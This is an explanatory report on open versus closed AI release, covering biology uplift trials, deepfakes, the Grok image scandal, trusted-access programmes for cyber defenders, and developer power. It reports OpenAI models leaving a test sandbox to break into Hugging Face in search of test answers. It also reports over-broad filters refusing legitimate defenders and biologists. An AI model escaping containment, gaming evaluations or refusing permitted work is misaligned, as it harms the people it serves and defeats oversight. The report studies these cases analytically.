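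| How fast can people repair the harm? | Days to months for software, but stolen data stays stolen | Slowly, and deaths are permanent | A website can delete a picture within hours, but copies survive |
| How bad is the worst case? | Hospitals, power or other essential services fail | A pandemic kills millions | Lasting harm to each victim, including children, and a very large number of victims |

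A model can make a sexual image almost entirely by itself, so access to the model matters a great deal. Making a biological weapon takes much more than a model, but the worst-case harm is far greater. Restrictions also hinder legitimate users more in biology, because many biologists need to study viruses, while few people have a good reason to make a nude image from a stranger's photograph.

### Two biology trials with opposite-looking results

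Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task when using an AI system. Researchers can measure it by giving some people a large language model (LLM) and others only the internet. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). But it was unclear whether such a model would let a beginner do anything in a laboratory that they couldn't do without it.

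Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on five tasks that together resembled the steps of making a virus, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

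Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

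These results don't rule out that AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results do make a very large effect unlikely, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025.

As they worked, participants who had AI grew less convinced that it was helping, while those who didn't have it grew more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource.

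A trial of computer-based tasks seemed to give the opposite answer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight test sets. Ten of the novices had backgrounds in subjects such as English or philosophy, and 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. They had up to 13 hours for some problems.

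| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices |
| Work | Physical laboratory tasks | Biology problems on a computer |
| Main models | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, o3; GPT-5 in the last weeks | o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet; Claude Opus 4 partway through |
| Measure | Share who completed the core tasks | Accuracy of answers |
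| Result with AI | 5.2% | Over 17% |
| Result with the internet only | 6.6% | About 5% |

Accuracy was about three and a half times higher in the AI group. Zhang and colleagues describe the group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four test sets that had expert scores. This doesn't mean the novices had become experts, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. On many tests, the models did better alone than novices did using them.

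Both trials used models from 2025, so the age of the models can't explain much of the difference, but the kind of work probably does. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. In one computer task, both groups received the scientific paper that the task was based on, and AI gave no clear advantage, perhaps because much of its value in other tasks had been in finding the right information.

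Faulty planning explains some of the laboratory novices' failures that had looked like poor practical skill. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked the participants' AI conversations and notebooks. One laboratory task began with a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials, but only 12 finished the task, so the practical work seemed to defeat nearly four in five of them. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a plan that could have worked, and 41% of those 29 finished the task.

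The people who planned correctly may also have been better at practical work, so 41% could be too high for everyone else. But bad advice from the models clearly explains some of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes and answered badly worded questions better. Repeating the trial with current models might therefore show more uplift.

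Hacking shows the same pattern as biology. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found mostly insignificant uplift for complete attacks in a trial with 157 people and models from 2025. Since then, models have become able to carry out long hacking tasks themselves, so a hacker's own skill matters less. Models can't yet do laboratory work themselves unless somebody connects them to an automated laboratory.

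### Are materials and skill the real limit?

Many sceptics think a would-be attacker's main problems are physical, because even a correct plan requires equipment, materials and practice, which a language model doesn't supply. Active Site's trial made the work easier than in reality, because the researchers provided a laboratory and materials and split the process into separate tasks. Even so, about 94% of the participants failed to complete the core tasks. If the sceptics are right, withholding a model adds only one obstacle to the many an attacker already faces, and it deprives every biologist who could have used the model.

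Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that "practical skill" includes both expert judgment and basic techniques. Expert judgment, such as working out why an experiment failed in a way nobody has documented, can take years to acquire. Basic techniques take weeks or months, and very many people have learned them. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 alone. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest forms of misuse require only the basic techniques.

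Active Site's results partly support both sides. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, well above what the researchers had expected. But hardly anyone completed the whole sequence in eight weeks, so people who learn individual techniques quickly may still be far from being able to combine them.

Novices may also be the wrong people to study. The five worrying biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in September all involved scientists (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Someone who already has a laboratory and knows how to work in it needs less that a model can't provide, and is better at spotting the model's mistakes.

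Anthropic tested more qualified people before releasing Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. In one exercise, six teams, each with a biologist and an AI specialist, designed a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with specialists in plant disease. They spent 16 hours on work that the graders thought would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Six teams are too few to measure the effect precisely, and the exercise produced plans, not working defences. In a separate exercise on attacks, every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from new weapons to be low, but higher than for any earlier model.

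The argument for caution doesn't require an attack to be likely. A rough measure of expected harm is

expected harm per year = chance of the catastrophe in a year × harm if it happens

As an invented example, if a deliberately caused pandemic had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 10 million people, the expected harm would be 1,000 deaths a year. A model that doubled the chance would add another 1,000 expected deaths a year, even though in almost every year no such pandemic happens and the people who wanted to withhold the model seem to have worried for no reason.

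The doubling has some connection to forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial with a twofold increase in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Active Site's plausible range stopped at 2.62, so the models of mid-2025 almost certainly did not provide fivefold uplift. The forecast is also an informed guess about a result nobody has seen.

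The weakness of this argument is that nobody knows whether the 1 in 10,000 figure is right. Someone could justify restricting almost any biological research by imagining a large enough catastrophe. The calculation should also include the benefits of research, since slower work on vaccines and treatments also leads to deaths. Anthropic's first restrictions seem to have been too broad. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August the company cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% because it had been stopping too much harmless work. It continued to block dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

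The case for caution is therefore much stronger for a narrow set of dangerous biological capabilities than for biology in general. For that set, it is also stronger than the case for caution about hacking, even though the evidence of uplift is weaker, because a company can restore its computers after an attack, whereas an epidemic cannot be reversed. Five months is also long enough to repair a lot of software, but seldom long enough to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine. So delaying a capability that everyone will eventually have is less useful in biology than in hacking, and lasting restrictions are more useful.

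Closed release also lets a developer correct a late mistake. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that rarely refused a set of risky biology requests when its outside filters were off. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the filters had made up for the missing refusals. If OpenAI had already published the early version's weights, the correction would have come too late.

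### Leaving viruses out of Evo 2

Evo 2 was an attempt to publish a biology model openly without its most dangerous abilities. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, developed it with several partners and released the weights, code and training data in February 2025. Evo 2 was trained on more than 9 trillion letters of DNA to predict the next letter in a genetic sequence, much as a language model learns to predict text. Biologists can use it to design new sequences or to judge whether a mutation is likely to be harmful.

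Before training, the developers removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants. They kept the genomes of viruses that infect only bacteria. Doctors may be able to use these viruses to treat antibiotic-resistant infections. The finished model was poor at predicting sequences from the excluded viruses, as the developers intended.

Filtering viruses out of genome data is easier than removing a dangerous subject from a language model's training text. Genome databases usually record which virus a sequence comes from, whereas dangerous knowledge can appear in any document, in any wording. The developers could therefore remove a well-defined group of viruses and still publish a model useful for most of biology. The exclusion mainly disadvantaged people who study those viruses, including some who work on vaccines.

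Someone with the data and expertise can undo at least part of the exclusion. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black, Hanke and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on viral sequences, and its predictions for other viruses improved. They tested these predictions on a computer, and making a virus would take much more. The exclusion probably does more to prevent accidental or casual misuse than to stop a capable laboratory, which already has other ways to study viruses.

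### Open image models

The need for materials and skill offers much less protection against fake sexual images. Anyone with an image model and a photograph of the victim has nearly everything they need to make one. Before such models, a convincing fake usually took patience and skill with editing software. This is partly why Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open image models considerable.

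People can fine-tune an open image model to reproduce a particular person's face and then share the result. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins and colleagues at the University of Oxford counted nearly 35,000 publicly downloadable models of this kind, 96% of which depicted women. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. These figures don't measure how many sexual images people made, because one person might download a model and never use it, while another might produce thousands of images in private.

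Some websites that distribute these versions have acted against them. Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in May 2025 after pressure from payment companies, but the ban did not affect existing copies.

Delaying a model's release does little to protect people from fake sexual images, because they can't use the time to fix a weakness, short of removing every photograph of themselves from the internet. To protect victims, somebody has to stop the images from spreading or refuse to make them, for as long as the tools exist.

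### Grok's closed service

Closed release should make refusal easier. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, is a closed service built into X, the social network xAI also owns. On 29 December 2025, according to Newswav, X users got a feature for altering real photographs. Many asked Grok to undress women or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok had created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, based on separate estimates by The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit. The Decoder reported that this happened over nine days.

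CCDH also made a broader estimate, covering men, women and children over 11 days. It took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had made, and an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) gives CCDH's estimate for images of children as 23,000, which is less precise than the total because it rests on only about 100 images in the sample. "Sexualised" is also a broad category, and the estimates don't establish how many of the images were illegal or how many of the people in them had consented. Even if a large share were harmless, the number of victims would be very large.

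xAI could have prevented much of this, since it had all of a closed developer's usual powers. Users had no need for a clever jailbreak, since they were asking in plain words on a public website. But Musk joined in at first, reposting generated pictures of himself and others, including Bill Gates, in bikinis, as The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* recounts. X warned that it would punish users who made illegal content, which left the responsibility with them.

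On 9 January X restricted the feature to paying users, but The Star reported that non-paying users could still use it to undress people in photographs. On 14 January, 16 days after the feature appeared, xAI added technical limits on such edits. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that had found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform.

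Keeping a model closed limits misuse only if the company that controls it chooses to use that control. In one respect Grok was worse than an open image model, because harassers could make pictures and reach an audience in the same place, without installing software. But these counts, like the counts of hacking cases, don't show that closed models cause more harm, because Grok posted its pictures where researchers could count them.

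Closed release did give governments a company to act against. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January. It can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026), and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, called the situation disgusting and shameful. xAI introduced its restrictions amid this pressure, which probably explains much of the change, though xAI also had customers and a reputation to consider.

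The formal process was much slower. Ofcom was still publishing updates on its investigation in October 2026, nine months after opening it. The blocks and the publicity seem to have worked faster than the threat of a fine, but they too depended on having a single service to block and a single owner to embarrass.

Regulators could not have made the same demands about a downloaded model, since there is no central service to change. They can still act against people who make illegal pictures and against websites that spread them. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading on their platforms. Such measures can work on pictures from any model, open or closed, because they apply where people share the pictures.

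## Can defenders get access while attackers are kept out?

Withholding a hacking model for a few months helps only if defenders can use good tools in the meantime. When the model-sharing website Hugging Face was investigating a break-in in July 2026, commercial AI models refused to help, so its staff used an open-weight Chinese model instead. AI companies are trying to prevent such refusals by checking who their users are. These checks suit established security teams but still exclude some legitimate defenders, who have little recourse.

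### The attack on Hugging Face

Over the weekend of 11 July, an AI system broke into some of the machines that run Hugging Face's service. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the system reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and keys to other systems). Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the models the public downloads. It closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

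To work out what the intruder had done, staff also had to analyze a record of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys. They first sent this material to leading commercial models through APIs, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. So they ran GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published a month earlier, on Hugging Face's own machines. With its help, they reconstructed the order of events and listed the credentials the intruder had touched. This took hours, and they estimated it would usually have taken days.

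Hugging Face did not yet know whose AI had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, with their refusals reduced and the usual filters off. Without being told to, the models left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that most of the models already had the answers that OpenAI's scoring program checked for, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

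OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed models reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI monitored models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in this test. It later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Its staff didn't connect the activity to Hugging Face until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

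### What one case can show

The incident shows that safeguards can block a legitimate defender in an emergency, and that the defender can use an open-weight model instead. Running the model locally also kept the attack records, and the credentials in them, on Hugging Face's own machines, which a hosted model with looser filters would not have done.

According to Hugging Face, its AI-assisted detection system had already flagged the break-in, and GLM-5.2 analysed the records. Some accounts credited the Chinese model with a larger role. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), a Reuters story, says that Hugging Face used the model "to rein in a rogue agent".

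One incident can't show how often filters obstruct defenders. Hugging Face did not name the models that refused, and Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) mentions only an unnamed model from a leading American company. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme after the attack, so the case doesn't show how a vetted defender would have fared. It also provides no comparison between open and closed release of the attacking models, because they were still inside the company that made them.

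Hugging Face's business depends on open models, which gives it a reason to publicise a story in which one solved the problem. The company was still restrained in its disclosure, where it called the episode "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its co-founder Clément Delangue went further on X, writing that all defenders need more powerful models "without restrictions". His proposal would also give attackers those models, unless someone verified who the defenders were before granting access.

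Lukasz Olejnik, an independent technology consultant and visiting senior research fellow at King's College London, told Reuters that restricting defenders puts them at a disadvantage while attackers can still get capable models. Whether he is right depends on the task. An attacker who wanted help reading computer records could have used GLM-5.2, as Hugging Face did, so the commercial models' refusals probably protected hardly anybody. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards also allowed help with building exploits, but closed models were still far better at that in July, so their refusals did deny attackers a capability they couldn't get from a downloadable model.

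### Why defenders and attackers ask for the same things

A company that finds a malicious program on its machines might paste it into a chatbot and ask what it does, and a criminal who bought the program and can't get it to work might ask the same question. Defenders also build exploits, because a working exploit is often the best evidence that a flaw is serious enough to repair immediately.

Defenders usually differ from attackers in having permission. OpenAI lets members of its programme work only on systems that they own, operate or have explicit authority to test. But a model can't tell from the wording of a request whether the user has permission, and criminals have learned to claim that they do. One extortionist told Claude Code that he was doing authorised security testing. A developer that accepts such claims helps criminals, but ignoring them blocks honest testers.

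Filters also make most of their mistakes on legitimate users because there are so many more legitimate users than malicious ones. In a hypothetical example, a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. A filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest, so it misses 50 malicious requests and blocks 19,980 legitimate ones.

| Invented example | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
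|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate requests | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| All requests | 20,930 | 979,070 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 20,930 blocked requests, 950 are malicious, or about 4.5%. The filter stops 21 requests from other people for every one it stops from an attacker. For even half of the blocked requests to be malicious, the developer would have to cut the share of legitimate requests that the filter blocks from 2% to less than 0.1%.

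The filter is still useful, because it reduces the malicious requests that get through from 1,000 to 50. For most people, a wrong block is a minor inconvenience. A programmer who can reword a question loses a minute. But the wrong blocks aren't spread evenly. If 50,000 of the legitimate requests concern security work and all the wrong blocks fall on those, the filter stops 40% of security work and wrongly blocks nobody else. If one of those security workers has an intruder in the network, the delay could be expensive.

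Companies sometimes knowingly accept limits on legitimate security work. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it sent some hacking-related questions to an older model instead. Dianne Penn, who manages Anthropic's research products, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would be affected (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026).

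### Checking the person as well as the request

Trusted-access programmes add information that a filter lacks, such as the user's name, employer and professional record. Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares them with the checks banks make on their customers. A bank confirms who a customer is, learns what is normal for that customer and looks harder at risky customers. Approval can be quick. A security researcher at AppSec Santa (2026) ran into Claude's filters one morning, applied for verification and was approved by the afternoon.

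Suppose the developer in the invented example vets the people behind 90% of the wrongly blocked requests and turns the filter off for them. Wrong blocks would fall from 19,980 to about 2,000. But some attackers will also get approved, or steal an approved account. If 1% of the malicious requests come from approved accounts, the number that get through rises from 50 to about 60. If 10% do, it rises to 145, nearly three times as many as before vetting.

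Vetting is worthwhile if it keeps almost all attackers out, but it also makes approved accounts more valuable to steal, so programmes ask applicants about login security as well as qualifications. They also keep some safeguards on for everyone. In an email published by Fintable (2026), Anthropic told one applicant that it would continue to block work such as ransomware development regardless of the person's status.

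### Three programmes

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April it widened the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber*. This approach relied on OpenAI's ability to check many people. Anthropic was instead relying on a short list of partners, with only about 40 organisations getting Mythos Preview at that point, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

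The two companies have since moved closer together. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and in October it let individuals apply for some access to its Mythos models. OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak and reserves the more permissive of its two tiers, Blue and Red, for organisations. Z.ai's scheme for GLM-5.3 ran for the two weeks in August before the company published the weights.

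The comparison below uses OpenAI's help pages, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, and reports on Z.ai by Reuters and Axios.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies? | Blue: adults, organisations and governments. Red: organisations only | Defense Access: individuals and organisations. Red Team and Specialized Access: organisations only | Security partners that Z.ai selected |
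| What does approval unlock? | Blue: fewer refusals on some models, for work such as investigating break-ins. Red: fewer refusals on the newest models, and specialised hacking models | Mythos in every tier. Defense: investigating break-ins and studying malware. Red Team: building exploits and authorised attacks. Specialized: testing critical systems such as power grids | Early use of GLM-5.3 in controlled settings |
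| What does the developer record? | Approval brings no exemption from OpenAI's usual data retention | Requests and answers, normally for 30 days with Mythos. Some organisations have exemptions | Z.ai said it monitored the model's work, but it can't see private copies |

Joining a programme doesn't guarantee access to the best model. A person with only Blue approval still faces the ordinary safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's leading model. Red approval doesn't automatically include GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that an organisation needs separate permission to use. Anthropic includes Mythos in its lowest tier but restricts what people may do with it. Both companies warn that approved users may still have requests refused.

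Z.ai's scheme looked similar at first. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai said only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions. But the published model refused none of Irregular's hacking requests, so the restriction lasted barely longer than the two weeks. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, now lists about 410,000 downloads in a month, though one user may account for many of them.

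Z.ai did keep one condition in the licence. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, companies that sell access to the model must pass a Z.ai security review if they and their affiliates take in more than $10 billion a year. That affects a few giant hosting companies and does nothing to identify the people who use the model. The vetting therefore gave Z.ai's partners a two-week head start, while OpenAI and Anthropic can keep vetting users for as long as they keep the weights private.

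Anthropic has also tried giving defenders a model's results without direct access to the model. Since August, its business customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their software for flaws and suggest patches, but they can't tell it to write an exploit. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the greatest risk comes from letting a malicious user steer the model directly. However, a list of flaws would also help an attacker who submitted somebody else's code. Anthropic intends the scans for code that customers own, but anyone can copy open-source code. A fixed tool also suits routine repairs better than an investigation like Hugging Face's, where staff couldn't know in advance what they would need to ask.

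### Who still can't get in

Connections probably helped organisations get access to Mythos before Anthropic had an open application process. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying the company for access. Clear rules are an improvement, but they favour applicants who already have credentials.

Small security firms can find the middle tier hard to enter. A testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access with any one of several proofs, such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm with none of these must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. A talented newcomer who works alone and has no such record will not qualify. The requirements help keep out criminals, who can register a company in an afternoon, but they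 measure reputation more directly than honesty or skill.

A firm that works for clients needs a further approval from Anthropic for each service it sells. For hospitals and small businesses that hire outsiders because they have no security staff, access therefore depends on whether a supplier has passed both reviews.

Volunteers who maintain open-source software can now apply to both companies as individuals, but only for the lower tiers and only with a paid plan. OpenAI also requires a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. Anthropic asks for a government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that an outside company, Persona, holds the images and that Anthropic can view them when necessary. These requirements may be trivial for a professional, but a volunteer has to pay to protect software that other people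 use for free, and one who works under a pseudonym has to reveal a legal name.

Maintainers can get some help without applying for model access. In August Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that repair open-source software. Z.ai offered to scan maintainers' projects with a GLM model and argued that small teams should not depend on a few closed developers for defensive tools. The offer also promotes Z.ai's products, but it addresses a gap in the American programmes.

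Access can also depend on which service a person uses. In *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a discussion on the support forum of the programming tool Cursor, a user asked how to join Anthropic's programme through Cursor and was told that enterprise teams could join but people on individual plans could not.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, received access in the June expansion. This was eight weeks after Anthropic's first partners started, so the two bodies missed around 40% of the 20 weeks gained by withholding Mythos Preview. Anthropic now reviews every application for its highest tier with the US government, which could complicate access for a foreign power company. OpenAI does not approve applicants from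 regions where its programme is unavailable.

Vetting also doesn't help organisations that can't let their data leave their own systems. Hugging Face valued GLM-5.2 partly because the stolen credentials stayed on its own machines, whereas Anthropic normally requires members of its programme to let it keep records. Anthropic has good reason to require this, because it would use the records to notice if an approved user turned to crime or lost control of an account. It is preparing a system that would let eligible organisations store the records in cloud storage they control. Until that is widely available, many defenders have to choose between confidentiality and access to the best models, unless they can run a good open-weight model themselves. Hugging Face advises defenders to have one ready before an attack, which is sensible for companies but not much use to small organisations, such as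 a village clinic, that lack the hardware and staff.

### Can an applicant appeal?

Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed the Red Team reviews. Both targets are too slow for somebody who first applies during an attack. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. Members who think a filter has wrongly blocked them can fill in a form, and Anthropic's staff will review the specific block.

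OpenAI gives individuals less recourse. Its troubleshooting guide for Daybreak says that people who fail verification may get another attempt, but that support staff can't override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. Applicants who don't know why they failed can't easily correct a mistake.

A security researcher at a large company, who wanted access for personal research, described this problem on OpenAI's forum in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. The researcher passed the identity check, but OpenAI's system still reported that it could not verify them or that their account was ineligible. Support staff said they could not escalate the case. Anthropic had approved the same person immediately. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had a reason it did not share, but the opposite decisions suggest that at least one of the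 companies is using a poor test.

OpenAI admitted that its verification process had a technical problem. After fixing it, the company removed access from the affected individual accounts and apologised. The owners had to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access.

Both companies judge their own decisions. An outside reviewer could be slow, and detailed reasons for each refusal might help criminals learn how to pass. But a company could tell an applicant which document was inadequate without revealing how it detects fraud, and could have a second employee reconsider the case. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, told Reuters that American developers should replace uniform refusals with "controlled capability allocation". A company that does this needs a reliable way to correct its mistakes, because a defender it wrongly rejects may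 have no comparable model to use.

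## Does closed release only move control to the developer?

Some critics argue that closed release changes who can misuse a model without reducing misuse, because the developer can ban criminals but its customers can't cut off the developer's own access.

1. Once a developer has trained a model with a dangerous capability, that capability exists, whether or not the developer shares it.
2. The people who hold it can misuse it themselves or favour certain clients.
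3. Restricting access removes the rivals and outside checks that might have restrained them.
4. So closed release moves misuse to the developer without reducing it.

The first three claims are all partly true. The conclusion still doesn't follow, because the developer might misuse the model much less than the public would have.

### Adding up misuse

Total misuse has three parts:

total misuse = misuse by outsiders + misuse by the developer and those it favours + misuse by anyone who steals or seizes the system

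Closed release reduces misuse by outsiders but can increase the other two parts of the total harm. It merely shifts control if that increase cancels out the reduction. In the earlier hypothetical example, safeguards stopped 80 of 100 attackers. We can assume that each attacker would otherwise do one unit of harm a year, and use invented figures for the other two parts as well.

| Invented example: units of harm a year | Open release | Closed release |
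|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 100 | 20 |
| The developer and those it favours | 5 | 15 |
| Anyone who steals or seizes the system | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 105 | 45 |

Here closed release more than halves the harm, even though it triples misuse by the developer and makes the model worth stealing. The critics would be right only if the second and third rows rose by a total of 80, but they rise by 20.

One terrible event could account for the other 60 units of expected harm. Suppose closed release also adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that the developer's leaders use the model to seize power, and that this would be as bad as 60,000 ordinary attacks. That adds 60 units of expected harm a year, which cancels the advantage of closed release. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 will still prefer closed release, while someone who puts it at 1 in 100 will think it reckless. We can't determine which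 of them is right by counting past incidents.

### Does the capability exist anyway?

A model exists before anyone shares it, but it does harm only when somebody uses it. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations, while GLM-5.3 was downloaded about 410,000 times in a month. Even if most of those downloads are duplicates or belong to honest users, far more people could misuse GLM-5.3 than Mythos Preview.

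A better version of the claim is that somebody else will soon build the same thing. Google once withheld the code for a technique that imitates artistic styles because of the risk of misleading images, but one person reproduced it in 11 days and published the result, according to *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023). Withholding code achieves almost nothing when the technique is so easy to rebuild. A leading AI model is much harder to rebuild, which is why Mythos Preview's advantage in building exploits lasted for months.

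Krikorian (2026), chief technology officer at Mozilla, objects in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that a developer's power to cut people off comes from its contract with them, so that power covers only the developer's own customers. Krikorian adds that the people feared by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "were never customers". But many of them were, including the extortionist and the Chinese espionage group of 2025, who both used Claude accounts until Anthropic banned them. Krikorian is right that a ban can't reach somebody who uses another company's model.

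### Do developers misuse their own models?

Some developers are known to have been reckless or permissive. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a poorly monitored test, and xAI let Grok's users make sexual images of strangers. Neither company deliberately used its model against a chosen victim. That is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders seldom see how a company uses its models internally and would probably miss such an attack.

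There is also some evidence of unequal access. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) predicted that developers with too many access requests would prefer collaborators who served their market interests. They also warned of "independence by permissions", in which academics do sound research but the developer in effect chooses their questions by deciding what they may examine.

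In June 2026, some early testers of Mythos Preview, including the security firm Dragos and the networking company Cisco, kept their access after a US export order shut down other versions. The EU agency ENISA lost its access, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). An early place on a developer's list was clearly valuable. But a government order caused this, so it doesn't show that Anthropic was rewarding its friends, and a security firm that keeps a useful tool isn't misusing it.

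### Who decides what counts as misuse?

A developer's terms of use can forbid things that mainly harm the developer. mkotlikov's *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* points out that Anthropic's usage policy bans distilling Claude, and that its consumer terms forbid using Claude to build competing products. The ban on distillation has a plausible safety purpose, because copying can spread dangerous abilities to models without safeguards. The ban on competing products less clearly protects anyone other than Anthropic.

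When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it put hidden limits on the model's help with developing leading AI models, so users wouldn't know when they were getting less effective help. The system card, a safety document published with the model, says Anthropic would weaken the help, for example by altering the user's request or the model's internal activity (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fortune (2026) described the limits as a switch to a less capable model, but the system card says these requests would not be passed to a different model.

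Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These percentages don't show how severe the limits are. Very few of Anthropic's customers develop leading AI models, so even a very severe rule aimed at them would affect only a tiny share of traffic and organisations.

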